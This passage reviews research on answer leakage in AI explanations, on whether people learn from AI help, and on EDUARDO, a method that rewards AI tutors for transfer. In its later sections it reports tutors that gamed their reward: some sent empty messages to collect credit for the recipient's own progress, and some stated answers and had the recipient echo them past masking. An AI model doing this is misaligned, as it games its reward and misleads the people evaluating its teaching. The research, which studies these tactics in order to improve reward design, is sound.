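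Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on answers that appeared early in the traces. They built a detector for the first appearance of the correct answer and recalculated the average height using only the part of each trace before that point. The 12 models ranked similarly under both calculations, with rank correlations from 0.608 to 0.923 and an average of 0.839. This is good evidence that stated answers don't determine which models rank higher. The comparison doesn't measure how much those answers contribute to the scores, because the ranking would stay the same if every model lost half its score. The detector also looks for the answer itself, so it would miss a trace that leaves only a trivial last step.

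The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th of the 12 for average height, and Kimi-K2-Thinking came first. Longer traces generally did better (a correlation of 0.68), though the ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for length. A short trace may skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. But the test measures whether a weaker model can finish the problem, and a trace that helps it do so may teach nothing it can use on other problems.

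### Having a judge look for leaks

A judge can check an unaltered explanation for giveaways. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) let a recipient model attempt each problem up to ten times. After each failure, an explainer model commented, with instructions not to reveal the answer. A judge model then read the correct solution, the attempt and the comment, and decided whether the comment leaked something that made the problem trivial. With 13 explainers and one recipient, on olympiad maths and linguistic puzzles, the judge flagged no more than 5% of comments. It flagged fewer when the explainer had not been given the answer or the solution.

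Leaks in 5% of comments can affect a large share of problems. A recipient that fails repeatedly gets nine comments, and if each had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The 29.3% figure for the untrained maths tutor counts whole conversations, so it isn't comparable with the 5% rate, which counts individual comments.

In the same experiments, explainers that knew the answer raised the share of linguistic puzzles solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. The improvement could be legitimate, because an explainer that knows the answer can locate the recipient's real mistake. But it can also steer the recipient towards the answer without stating it, and a judge looking for obvious leaks would miss much of that. Cupiał and colleagues treat the results with answer access as an upper bound, partly because of possible leakage.

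They also print a conversation from a third task, outside the audit, which shows how hard it can be to tell an explanation from a leaked answer. The solution to this visual puzzle is four copies of a coloured shape arranged in a cross, and the difficulty lies in working out how each copy is turned. The explainer told the recipient all four rotations, and the next attempt was right. The explainer had done the hard part of the puzzle. But it had not literally revealed the answer, since the recipient still had to draw the grid, so a judge following the letter of the instructions would probably find no leak.

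Researchers can measure a judge's errors by giving it explanations with planted leaks and others known to be clean. If it flags a share *d* of the leaks and a share *f* of the clean explanations, and flags a share *o* of the real ones, the true rate is about

$$\frac{o-f}{d-f}$$

If a judge flags 5% of comments, catches half of all leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean comments, the true leak rate is 0.04 ÷ 0.49, or about 8%. The planted leaks have to resemble the real ones, because a judge that catches every "The answer is True" may catch few leading questions.

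People's ratings can't replace such an audit, because people seem to like explanations that make the answer obvious, whether or not the reasons are good. When Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether a model could infer the label from the explanation alone.

### Averaging over leaking and non-leaking items

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), the measure that Hase and colleagues proposed, leaves every explanation as it is and sorts the items instead. One group contains the items whose explanations leak by the explanation-only test, and the other contains the rest. LAS is the plain average of the aided gains in the two groups:

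$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

The leaking and non-leaking groups each count for half the score, regardless of size. Otherwise, the non-leaking explanations would hardly affect it in a dataset like e-SNLI, where nearly all the human explanations leak.

Pruthi and colleagues object that LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because the nonleaking group is empty, and that it can be high when all but one leak. Suppose 999 of 1,000 explanations state the answer, and the recipient gets 60% of those items right alone and all of them right with the explanation. The leaking group's gain is 40 points. The remaining item can have a gain of −100, 0 or 100 points, which makes LAS −30, 20 or 70. That one item can move LAS by 100 points, and if its gain is 0, the 20 points come entirely from explanations that state the answer.

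LAS limits the weight of the leaking items but doesn't remove the cue from them, so half of the score can still come from leaks. When Jiang and colleagues calculated LAS for their yes-or-no questions, statements that merely merged the question with its answer scored 0.131, while the human-written facts scored 0.024. LAS was undefined for both sets of explanations that included the answer outright. In the expense office, a reader asked to predict A's own verdicts could find them all in the notes, so A's LAS would be undefined too.

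Sorting items also introduces a confound, because items without a hint may be harder than the rest. A clear case is easy to decide and easy to explain in a way that gives the answer away. Hase and colleagues found with one of their methods that leaks tended to occur on items where the recipient could already guess the output from the question.

Suppose a recipient working alone gets 70% of the leaking items right and 30% of the others. The explanations' reasoning adds 10 points in both groups, and the cue adds another 20 on the leaking items. Aided accuracy is then 100% on the leaking items and 40% on the others. Of that 60-point difference, 40 points come from difficulty and 20 from the cue, so comparing only aided accuracy would overstate the cue's effect. Comparing gains, as LAS does, gives 30 points against 10, and the difference is the cue's true effect of 20. However, a recipient who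 already gets 95% right can't gain more than 5 points, which limits what gains can measure.

Comparing the same items in two wordings is safer. Half the readers see an item with its original explanation and the other half see it with the neutral version, and the two groups swap versions on the next item. Item difficulty then affects both wordings equally.

### The two tests together

The company can now combine neutral wording with the test that withholds explanations on new claims.

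| Explainer | Original wording | Neutral wording | New claims, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – | 60 |
| A | 95 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 62 |
| B with A's phrases | 96 | 85 | 80 |

A's gain disappears when the wording changes, so it came from the phrase. C's gain survives the new wording but not the move to new claims, as one would expect of facts about particular claims. B keeps all of its gain when the wording changes and most of it on new claims, because its readers learned to compare dates. Neither test alone could separate all three explainers. The explainer in the last row both leaks answers and teaches a reusable rule, and it would be a mistake to reject it for the leak when the company could change the phrases.

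Showing that scores fall for A's readers takes far fewer readers than showing that scores hold steady for B's. With 20 claims per reader, separate readers for each wording and the same assumptions as before about how readers vary, three readers per wording are enough to detect a fall from 95 to 60. Detecting the fall from 96 to 85 takes 16 readers per wording. To rule out a 5-point loss for B, from 85 to 80, the company would need about 131. Giving each reader some claims in each wording would reduce these numbers, because differences in skill between readers would largely cancel out.

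## What people retain from explanations and AI help

Readers in the expense office learn nothing they can use on their own from A's phrases. Experiments with real people give less clear-cut results, because people can study an explanation, copy the answer from it, ignore it or give up. The experiments below measure how people perform with help and again after it is removed.

### Nutrition questions with and without a recommendation

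Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two pictured meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each participant answered three different questions on each of eight such facts. The first question measured what they already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third measured what they had learned. The third question tested near transfer, because participants had to apply the same fact to a different pair of meals.

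Every experiment included two kinds of help without AI. With minimal feedback, participants answered alone and then found out whether they were right. With explanation feedback, they also read the relevant fact after answering. The third kind of help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. In the first experiment, it gave a recommendation and the fact before participants answered. In the second, participants answered alone, then saw both and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the fact before answering. The assistant was always right, but participants were told only that it was right most of the time.

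The researchers scored each person's improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$c = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}$$

Someone who gets one of the first three questions right and two of the later three has made half the possible improvement, so *c* is 0.5. When a score falls, the formula divides the drop by the first score, so a fall from two to one gives −0.5. The table shows the averages.

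| What the assistant gave | People | Gain with help: assistant | Gain with help: minimal feedback | Later gain: assistant | Later gain: minimal feedback | Later gain: explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact | 251 | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Both, after an initial answer | 268 | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Fact only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

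The assistant improved decisions in all three experiments, but people learned more than they did with minimal feedback only when it left out the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and found the same pattern. (The paper gives the size of this second sample as 270 in some places and 300 in others.)

The two findings that people did not learn are fairly convincing. Unlike the small human test by Pruthi and colleagues, these experiments had enough participants to detect quite small differences. The same participants also learned from the same facts when they read them as feedback, so the facts were learnable and the test could detect learning.

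The comparison between the three designs is less reliable, because no experiment included more than one of them. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid crowdworkers. But the repeat of the third experiment used only volunteers, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Why working out the answer might matter

Without the recommendation, people could still work out the answer from the explanation. Someone who reads that avocados are high in fat can look for the meal with avocado in it. But they have to connect the fact to the meals themselves, and the same fact will be useful on the next question. When the recommendation is shown, they can choose the right meal without reading the fact.

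Gajos and Mamykina took this idea from research on navigation. In one experiment they cite, people using a map that showed their location found their way equally well with or without arrows marking where to turn, but those without arrows learned more about the area.

Having to work out the answer can't fully explain these results, though. People who received explanation feedback were told the right answer and the reason for it, and they learned about as much as people who had to infer the answer. The second experiment is even harder to explain, because people there also answered first and then saw the right answer with the same fact, yet they learned no more than people who received minimal feedback.

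Gajos and Mamykina suggest several reasons for this. People may have paid more attention to facts from human experts than to facts from an AI system, or more attention to a verdict on their own answer than to optional advice. They may also have accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the reason given for it. The first suggestion fits poorly with the third experiment, where people learned from the assistant's facts. Perhaps people study an explanation mainly when they need it to find the answer or have just learned that they were wrong.

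The page layout could also have contributed. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment but to the recommended answer in the other two. The researchers doubt the arrows mattered much, because people learned from explanation feedback without any arrows. An experiment that changed only the arrows would show whether they had an effect.

Nobody directly measured how hard participants were thinking, but a questionnaire on how much people enjoy demanding mental work gives some indirect evidence that effort mattered. Among participants shown only the fact, high scorers had a later gain of 0.388, compared with 0.255 for low scorers. The two groups didn't differ significantly with either kind of feedback. If effort is the reason, leaving out recommendations will be least helpful to the people least inclined to think about the explanation.

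The assistant's perfect accuracy limits what we can conclude about real AI systems. A person who reasons carefully from a false fact will choose the wrong meal and may remember the false fact. The inference was also easy because people chose between only two meals. A doctor choosing among ten treatments could learn a fact about one of them and still not know which to pick.

### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

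Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The lessons took place at a large school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023 (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic and pupils then practised on set problems. One group had only their textbooks and notes. Another group could also use GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group could use GPT Tutor, which had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. Each session ended with an exam on similar problems, without computers, books or notes. Both practice and exam scores counted towards pupils' grades.

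During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. These are relative differences, so if the control group had averaged 30 out of 100, the other two would have averaged about 44 and 68. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication.

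The hint-giving tutor therefore avoided the harm but produced no measurable gain on the exam, even though its pupils had scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice minutes earlier. The Othello players in the experiment by Li and colleagues likewise did much better with their assistant, but without it they did about the same as the others.

Withholding answers may not explain all of the difference in exam results between the two chatbots' users, because the researchers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions, while GPT Base had to solve the problems itself. Dolan reports that GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Most of its users asked for the answer and copied what they got. Some of them may have done badly on the exam because they had practised with faulty arithmetic or a faulty method, rather than because the chatbot had done the work for them.

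To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed another group whose chatbot gave full, correct solutions. If that group had also fallen behind on the exam, wrong answers could not have been the reason. The tutor's hints came from correct solutions, which also helps explain its larger effect on practice scores.

Pupils misjudged how much they had learned. The GPT Base group thought they had learned as much as the others, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done better on the exam than the control group. The experiment covered only mathematics in one school, and the exams came straight after practice. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, points out that GPT Tutor relied on fairly simple instructions, so a better tutor might raise exam scores.

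### Answers, hints and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which the AI assistant had the correct solution to every problem, so wrong answers can't explain the results. In the first, 354 adults in the United States worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a full solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

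People who had used the assistant solved 57% of those last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. They also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence.

These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions could still meet that threshold by copying from the assistant. After all exclusions, the assisted group had lost 6 of its 191 members and the control group 43 of its 163, so the control group had probably lost many more of its weakest members.

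The second experiment excluded people based on a separate pretest, and the two groups lost similar shares of their members. Among the 585 people analyzed, the assisted group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%. That difference is statistically significant but only about a third as large as in the first experiment. The difference in skipping shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant.

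A third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Among the 168 people in the analysis, those who had practised with the assistant got 76% right when working alone, compared with 89% for the control group. They also skipped 8% of questions, compared with 1% for the control group, counting any answer within five seconds as a skip.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant.

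| Use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change in solve rate since pretest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 |
| Control group, no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 |

People who asked for answers did worst, and those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. This doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't, because participants chose how to use the assistant. In the third row, people who ignored the assistant practised alone, much as the control group did, yet they solved 12 points more. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with.

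The same kind of difference could explain some or all of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. The groups had similar pretest scores, but a pretest of three easy problems can't detect differences in determination or in skill at harder problems. Only the 6-point difference between the full groups comes from a randomized comparison.

Even that difference may have causes besides relying on the assistant. Participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer during practice, so the control group, which made more mistakes, saw more corrections. The instructions also encouraged the control group, but not the assisted group, to use pen and paper and take their time. People already using pen and paper had an advantage when the sidebar disappeared.

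One of the three final problems had also appeared during practice. Control participants had already worked through it and, if they got it wrong, had seen the solution. Someone who had copied the answer might not remember anything about it. The test therefore measured memory of that problem as well as skill with fractions.

### Help with puzzles, for a price

The ordering puzzles of Wu and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of answers alone, because the help button gave positions without any reasoning. Of the 124 people analyzed, some had no button, some lost 0.1 points per press, and others lost 0.18. Those who lost 0.1 points pressed it about twice as often on average as those who lost 0.18 (6.67 times against 3.33), though this difference passes only a lenient statistical test.

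The evidence for harm is weak, as it was in the earlier comparison of improvement rates. In the final phase, when no one had the button, the three groups placed objects equally accurately. But people who had had cheap help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had the button. The slower times are what one would expect if they had done less of the reasoning themselves during practice.

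The number of button presses didn't predict improvement once the researchers took initial ability into account, but the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help did. In the researchers' model, one more minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times in the final phase. Someone who struggles with a puzzle before asking for help may therefore learn more than someone who asks immediately, even if they press the button equally often.

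This association is uncertain, since the 95% interval for its strength runs from just above zero (0.002) to 0.246. People also chose how long to work alone, so a more patient person might both wait longer before asking and improve more for other reasons.

### Programming hints that ask for a reason

In *An Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Programming Hints*, Marwan, Williams and Price (2019) randomly assigned people to different kinds of hint. The analysis included 201 crowdworkers who said they had never programmed. They had 15 minutes to build a block-based program that would draw a polygon with as many sides as the user asked for.

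One group had no hints. Another could open a hint every two minutes. Each hint showed the next change to make and explained what the new block did and why it was useful. A third group had the same hints, each with a question such as "Why do you think the system recommended this hint?", and had to type at least 20 characters before closing the hint. Everyone then had 15 minutes without hints to write a program that drew a strip of triangles.

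The researchers divided each task into four objectives. The first two were the same in both tasks, while the last two required people to use loops and drawing in a new way.

| Hints in the first task | People | First-task objectives completed | Second-task objectives completed | Completed both repeated objectives in the second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 41.2% |
| Explained hints | 79 | 2.53 | 1.90 | 49.3% |
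| Explained hints with a question | 59 | 2.80 | 2.47 | 67.7% |

Explained hints helped people with the first task but not the second. People who also had to answer questions did best on the second task, but the overall difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Marwan and colleagues then compared the groups on the two repeated objectives alone, where the group with questions did significantly better than both others. They chose this comparison after seeing the inconclusive overall result, so it needs confirming in a new experiment. The questions did not significantly improve performance on the two new objectives.

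The questions did change how people used the hints. People who had to answer a question typically kept a hint open for 27 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for those who didn't. They also opened fewer hints but followed more of the ones they opened. Both groups could see the same explanations, so whether readers have to do something with an explanation may matter more than its content. This is also the most plausible reading of the nutrition experiments.

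No group answered questions without seeing hints, so stopping to reflect might have helped on its own. In interviews before the main experiment, three of ten students called the questions confusing or unhelpful. Most of those three had not finished both programming tasks, so the students who most needed to understand the hints may have been the least able to explain them.

### Solutions that taught mathematics

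Seeing an answer doesn't always prevent learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems in four subject areas. People who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, a statistically significant difference from the 1.85% improvement among people without help. Help written by human tutors didn't produce a significant gain, but the two kinds of help didn't differ significantly.

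The help consisted of worked solutions, which give away the answer but also show steps that people can try on the next problem.

This result contradicts the drop among the Turkish pupils less directly than it seems to, because the control groups had very different alternatives to AI help. The pupils without a chatbot had just heard a lecture and could consult their textbooks and notes while practising. In the ChatGPT experiment, people without help improved by less than two percent, so even moderately useful instruction could easily do better. Whether help appears to teach depends partly on how much people would have learned without it.

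### Other reasons for doing worse alone

When people do worse after losing an AI assistant than people who never had one, they may have improved less without losing any skill. This happened in the ordering puzzles to the people who could easily get help.

Recommendations may have done no detectable harm in the nutrition experiments because people can't work out facts by practising, such as that soy beans contain more protein than most other beans. Someone who already knows this gains little from more questions, and someone who doesn't can only guess, so they lose little useful practice by copying the recommendation. People learn fractions and ordering puzzles largely by doing them, so they lose more by copying the answers.

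Copying answers also saves time, which people may spend on something else. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* describes a study of students who began using AI tools on their own. They spent 30% less time on homework than students who had not and scored 18% higher on it, but after five months their monthly exam results were 20% lower than the other students'. The researchers inferred the effect from differences in when students adopted the tools, not from random assignment, so students who were already losing interest may have adopted them sooner.

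If the effect is real, it could come from leaked answers, fewer hours of work, or both. One student might finish early because the chatbot did the homework, while another gets excellent explanations and stops after half the exercises. Both lose practice, but only the first loses it because of leaked answers. Researchers could distinguish these students by reading their conversations with the chatbot, but not by looking at their exam scores.

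Low motivation can also reduce scores, even when people know just as much. In the second fraction experiment, the assisted group solved 71% of the final problems and skipped 10%, while the control group solved 77% and skipped 7%. Skips counted as wrong answers. Among attempted problems, the assisted group solved about 79% and the control group about 83%, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4. Unwillingness to try probably accounts for part of the original gap, but the exact share is unclear because people tend to skip problems they would have got wrong.

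Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people skipped problems. After getting answers in seconds, people may feel that working alone takes unreasonably long. They may also have had too little independent practice to discover that they could solve the problems. Both explanations could be true even if no one had forgotten how to do fractions. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing a useful tool partway through and didn't care about three more problems that didn't affect their pay.

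Paying people for correct answers in the final test would help separate motivation from skill. Wu and colleagues paid 18 cents for each ordering puzzle solved in the last phase of their experiment. In that phase, people who had had cheap help were slower than people who had had none, but no less accurate. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an experimenter could easily repeat the fraction test and pay half of the participants for each correct answer. If the gap closed among the paid participants, the unpaid participants who had had help had mostly stopped trying. If the gap stayed the same, those who had had help had probably learned less during practice.

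## Rewarding explainers for what recipients can do later

If people do worse on later problems after an assistant has given them answers, an obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for how well they do on later problems. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried this with a simulated recipient in *The Assistance Dilemma*. The title is an education research term for the problem that a pupil given too little help gets stuck, while a tutor who gives too much does the pupil's work. Their training method, EDUARDO, builds on the 2025 tutor of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, which was rewarded for the recipient's success on the same problem they had just discussed. Macina, Kapur and Sachan used EDUARDO to train tutor models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

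### How EDUARDO measures a gain

The method needs two versions of every problem, one for the conversation and one for the test. Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite maths problems with new numbers or a new story but the same solution structure. The model then solved each rewritten problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only those where the two answers matched. They also rejected variants that were very easy for the recipient, or much easier or harder than the original. Their dataset has 8,671 pairs. In one pair, the original problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and the variant is to find the same sum for 34,034, which is 50.

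The recipient is the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learned from the 2025 tutor. Before any conversation, it attempts the variant 16 times, and its share of right answers is the pre-test score. This timing prevents the tutor from lowering the score to make its teaching look better.

The tutor and recipient then discuss the original problem for up to 22 turns. The tutor sees neither the variant nor a solution to the original. Afterwards, the recipient attempts the variant another 16 times. It can see the conversation, but with "(hidden)" in place of each tutor message, so it can use only what it wrote itself.

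As in the nutrition experiments, the learning gain is the share of the possible improvement that the recipient achieved. A rise from 0.30 to 0.50 is 0.20 out of a possible 0.70, or 0.29. A rise from 0.65 to 0.75 gives the same gain, because the recipient had less room to improve. If the score falls, the gain is the change in score, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 gives −0.20.

The tutor receives this gain as its reward only if the conversation passes two conditions. A judge model checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor did not hand over the solution. It votes three times on each condition and the majority decides. A conversation that fails either condition earns −0.2, however much the recipient improved. (The method also reduces positive gains when the tutor writes or privately reasons at too great a length.)

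The tutor fails if it states the final answer before the recipient does, names the key method before the recipient has attempted anything, or leaves the recipient only arithmetic to do. Phrasing a hint as a question doesn't exempt it, so "What do you get when you factor out *x*?" counts as telling the recipient to factor out *x*.

### Why telling can survive a test on new problems

To find out what each part of the recipe contributes, Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full recipe and then with one part removed at a time. All four tutors were tested on the same 494 new problems. The recipient attempted variants of these problems without seeing the tutor's messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the reward, judged handover.

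| Training | Transfer gain | Gain on the discussed problem | Conversations with handover | Replies rated above a human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the pass-or-fail conditions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the unseen variant | 0.23 | 0.40 | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 0.39 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

(For the last column, a scoring model compared the tutor's replies with what human teachers wrote at the same points in a collection of lessons.)

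The transfer gain is nearly the same in every row, but handover varies widely. Without the pass-or-fail conditions, the tutor gave away the solution in most conversations, and the recipient did about as well on new problems as with them.

Testing readers on new items removes the reward for giving away answers but doesn't penalize it. In the expense office, suppose the company pays explainers according to their readers' scores on new claims. It no longer has any reason to prefer A, whose telltale phrases teach nothing. But B's readers score 80 on new claims whether or not B also uses those phrases, so B's pay stays the same and B has no reason to drop them.

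Training compares conversations about the same problem. If the tutor hands over the solution in eight of 16 conversations, and both halves earn 0.24 on average, then handing it over has no average effect on the scores. Apart from chance drift, the tutor will keep its initial habit, which for language models is usually to give the answer.

It is unclear how strong that habit was here. The untrained 4B model handed over the solution in 17% of conversations, but it used its whole allowance on private reasoning so often that 70% of its messages reached the recipient empty and couldn't give anything away. So we don't know how training without the conditions affected the handover rate, if at all.

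The conditions are easier to set than the penalty in the 2025 reward, which had to outweigh a real advantage from telling. Suppose telling and teaching both produce a gain *g*, and the judge rejects a share *d* of conversations that tell and a share *f* of those that teach. The average rewards are

$$\text{telling: } (1-d)g - 0.2d \qquad \text{teaching: } (1-f)g - 0.2f$$

Teaching earns (*d* − *f*)(*g* + 0.2) more than telling. This difference is positive for any judge that rejects telling more often than teaching, so the penalty doesn't have to exceed a minimum size.

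This may also be why handover was more common without the unseen variant. If the test repeats the discussed problem, a recipient that has copied the answer into its own message can use it. Suppose telling then produces a gain of 0.9 and teaching 0.3, and the judge rejects half of the telling conversations and a tenth of the teaching ones. Telling earns 0.35 on average and teaching 0.25. If both produce a gain of 0.3, as they might on a variant, telling earns only 0.05 and teaching still earns 0.25. The measured gains give this explanation limited support, because the tutor trained without the variant achieved a gain of only 0.40 on the discussed problem, compared with 0.37 for the full recipe.

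### How far to trust the ablation

Macina and colleagues trained each version once, at one size, and warn that the results don't establish that every part is necessary. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, which can be considerable, as the irregular results of the 2025 penalty sweep suggest. The 30-point difference from removing the conditions is probably too large to be chance, but the 16-point difference from removing the variant is less certain.

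The version without masking can't be compared with the others because about 27% of its messages were empty and 40% of its conversations were cut short. Its 13% handover rate is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and it's unclear how much masking matters.

The researchers also removed both pass-or-fail conditions at once. The correctness condition rejects more than factual errors, including asking the recipient to repeat what the tutor just said, so it may account for part of the difference in handover.

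Rewarding transfer did not clearly increase it. The tutor trained on variants had a transfer gain of 0.25, against 0.23 for the tutor trained on the discussed problem. The published intervals are consistent with a true advantage for variants of up to about 0.08, or with a slight disadvantage. The tutor trained on variants received much better ratings against human teachers (78% against 56%), but those ratings are a scoring model's assessment of the replies, not a measure of what anyone learned from them.

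The 27-billion-parameter tutor provides better evidence that the full recipe improves transfer. Training raised its transfer gain from 0.22 to 0.29, while its gain on the discussed problem barely changed (0.44 to 0.46). Its handover rate was 9% both before and after training, so a drop in handovers doesn't explain the improvement. Again, there was only one training run, and the same model simulated the recipient in training and in the test.

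### What gets past the mask

Masking removes the tutor's messages before the test but leaves the recipient's, which may repeat what the tutor wrote. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the recipient to repeat it. They call this "answer-echo laundering".

Copying the tutor's working can help a recipient on a variant, even though copying the final answer can't. In the pair about prime factors, 85,085 is 5 × 17,017 and 34,034 is 2 × 17,017. Suppose the tutor says that 17,017 is 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and asks the recipient to write that down. The recipient then has four of the five prime factors in the next problem in its notes. It could score well there without knowing how to factor a number, and the tutor would still be rewarded for transfer.

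The recipient can also copy a whole method. One problem in another pair is to count the triangles that have whole-number sides, an even perimeter, and two sides of 5 and 2,008. The variant uses 7 and 2,024. The answers are 4 and 6, and when the two given sides differ, the answer is always one less than the shorter one. A tutor could dictate that rule, and the recipient could use it to solve the variant. The rule is reusable, so dictating it is not answer leakage in the sense of giving away one item's label. But the recipient would not know why the rule works and might apply it to triangles with odd perimeters.

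The rule against asking for repetition should catch both cases when the tutor asks openly. The researchers also read conversations and had a separate judge estimate how much of the work the recipient did itself. They don't report how much copying remained in the final tutors.

Even if the recipient works everything out unaided, some of what it writes will be specific to one problem. Its notes include the first problem's answer, for example, which helps only if that problem comes up again. This probably explains why gains are much larger on the discussed problem than on the variant (0.46 against 0.29 for the trained 27B tutor), although the two kinds of problem are about equally hard for the recipient.

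This procedure does not change the recipient model. The model can read its notes throughout the test, and without them it would score as it did on the pre-test. The test is like an open-book exam that a person takes straight after the lesson.

### Gains with tutors that give everything away

On the EDUARDO test, the 2025 tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, with a transfer gain of 0.13. Its untrained base model gave it away in 93%, with a gain of 0.14. If hidden messages can't help and the answer to one problem doesn't solve another, the recipient must have improved in some other way.

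Macina and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the recipient's own attempts. On the pre-test, the recipient has only the question. By the post-test, it has written down some thoughts about a very similar problem and can build on them, whatever the tutor said. The researchers also saw tutors exploit this during development by sending messages without content to earn reward for the recipient's unaided improvement.

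The untrained 4B tutor left 70% of its messages empty and still had a transfer gain of 0.10, which suggests that most of the 0.13 would occur without a tutor. This is only a rough estimate, because the other 30% of its messages may have helped.

Random variation also raises the average gain slightly. The calculation divides improvements by the room for improvement but leaves declines as they are, so chance fluctuations don't cancel out. If a recipient's true score stays at 0.30 and only the 16 later attempts vary, the average gain is about 0.02 rather than zero.

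The published results include no recipient that only practised, for instance with a tutor that replied "go on" to everything. If such a recipient gained 0.10, the full recipe's gain from teaching would be 0.15 rather than 0.25. This omission affects training less than it affects judgments of how well the tutors teach, because training compares conversations about the same problem, and all of them benefit from the practice.

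### One tutor, two leak rates

The rates of 83% and 93% are far above those that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported for their penalized tutors and the base model, even though the base model had not changed.

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate of the base model | 29.3% | 93% |
| Leak rate of the trained tutor | 5.4% to 25.1%, depending on the penalty | 83% |
| Judge model | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
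| Judge sees the correct answer | No | Yes |
| Longest conversation | 16 turns | 22 turns |
| How the conversation opens | An attempted solution from the recipient, or the tutor's first message | The recipient's first thoughts or questions |

Macina and colleagues don't specify which penalty their copy of the tutor was trained with. Training without any penalty would explain its 83% leak rate, since the version trained that way leaked about as often in 2025. But it wouldn't explain the change in the base model's result, so the tests must differ.

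The judge's instructions are probably the main reason, assuming Gemini followed the same rules as the training judge. The 2025 judge mainly checked whether tutors gave away the answer or the whole solution, and its instructions explicitly allowed them to correct mistakes and clarify ideas. The 2026 rules forbid even naming the key method too soon. In one conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as free of leaks, the tutor begins by reminding the recipient that perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero. The recipient hasn't tried anything yet, so the 2026 judge might well reject the conversation because of that first message.

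The way conversations can open in the 2026 test makes such rejections more likely. In the 2025 test, many conversations began with the recipient's attempt at a full solution, after which the tutor may name a method under either set of rules. In the 2026 test, the recipient can open with a question such as "How do I do this?", which does not count as an attempt under the tutor's instructions, so a tutor that replies by naming the method fails immediately.

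Longer conversations can explain only a small part of the difference. If the base model had the same chance of leaking in every message, a 29.3% rate over eight tutor messages would become about 38% over eleven. The tutor's instructions also changed. The old ones mainly forbade revealing the answer, while the new ones add several conditions about when the tutor may name a method. A small model may follow the longer instructions less well, but there is no direct evidence of this. Both tests used the same recipient model and problems from the same collection, so those are unlikely causes.

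The stricter judge allows some useful hints. It found handover in only 9% of conversations with the untrained 27B model, even though that model's recipient gained 0.44 on the discussed problem. The 7B tutor gave away far more, but its recipient gained 0.22.

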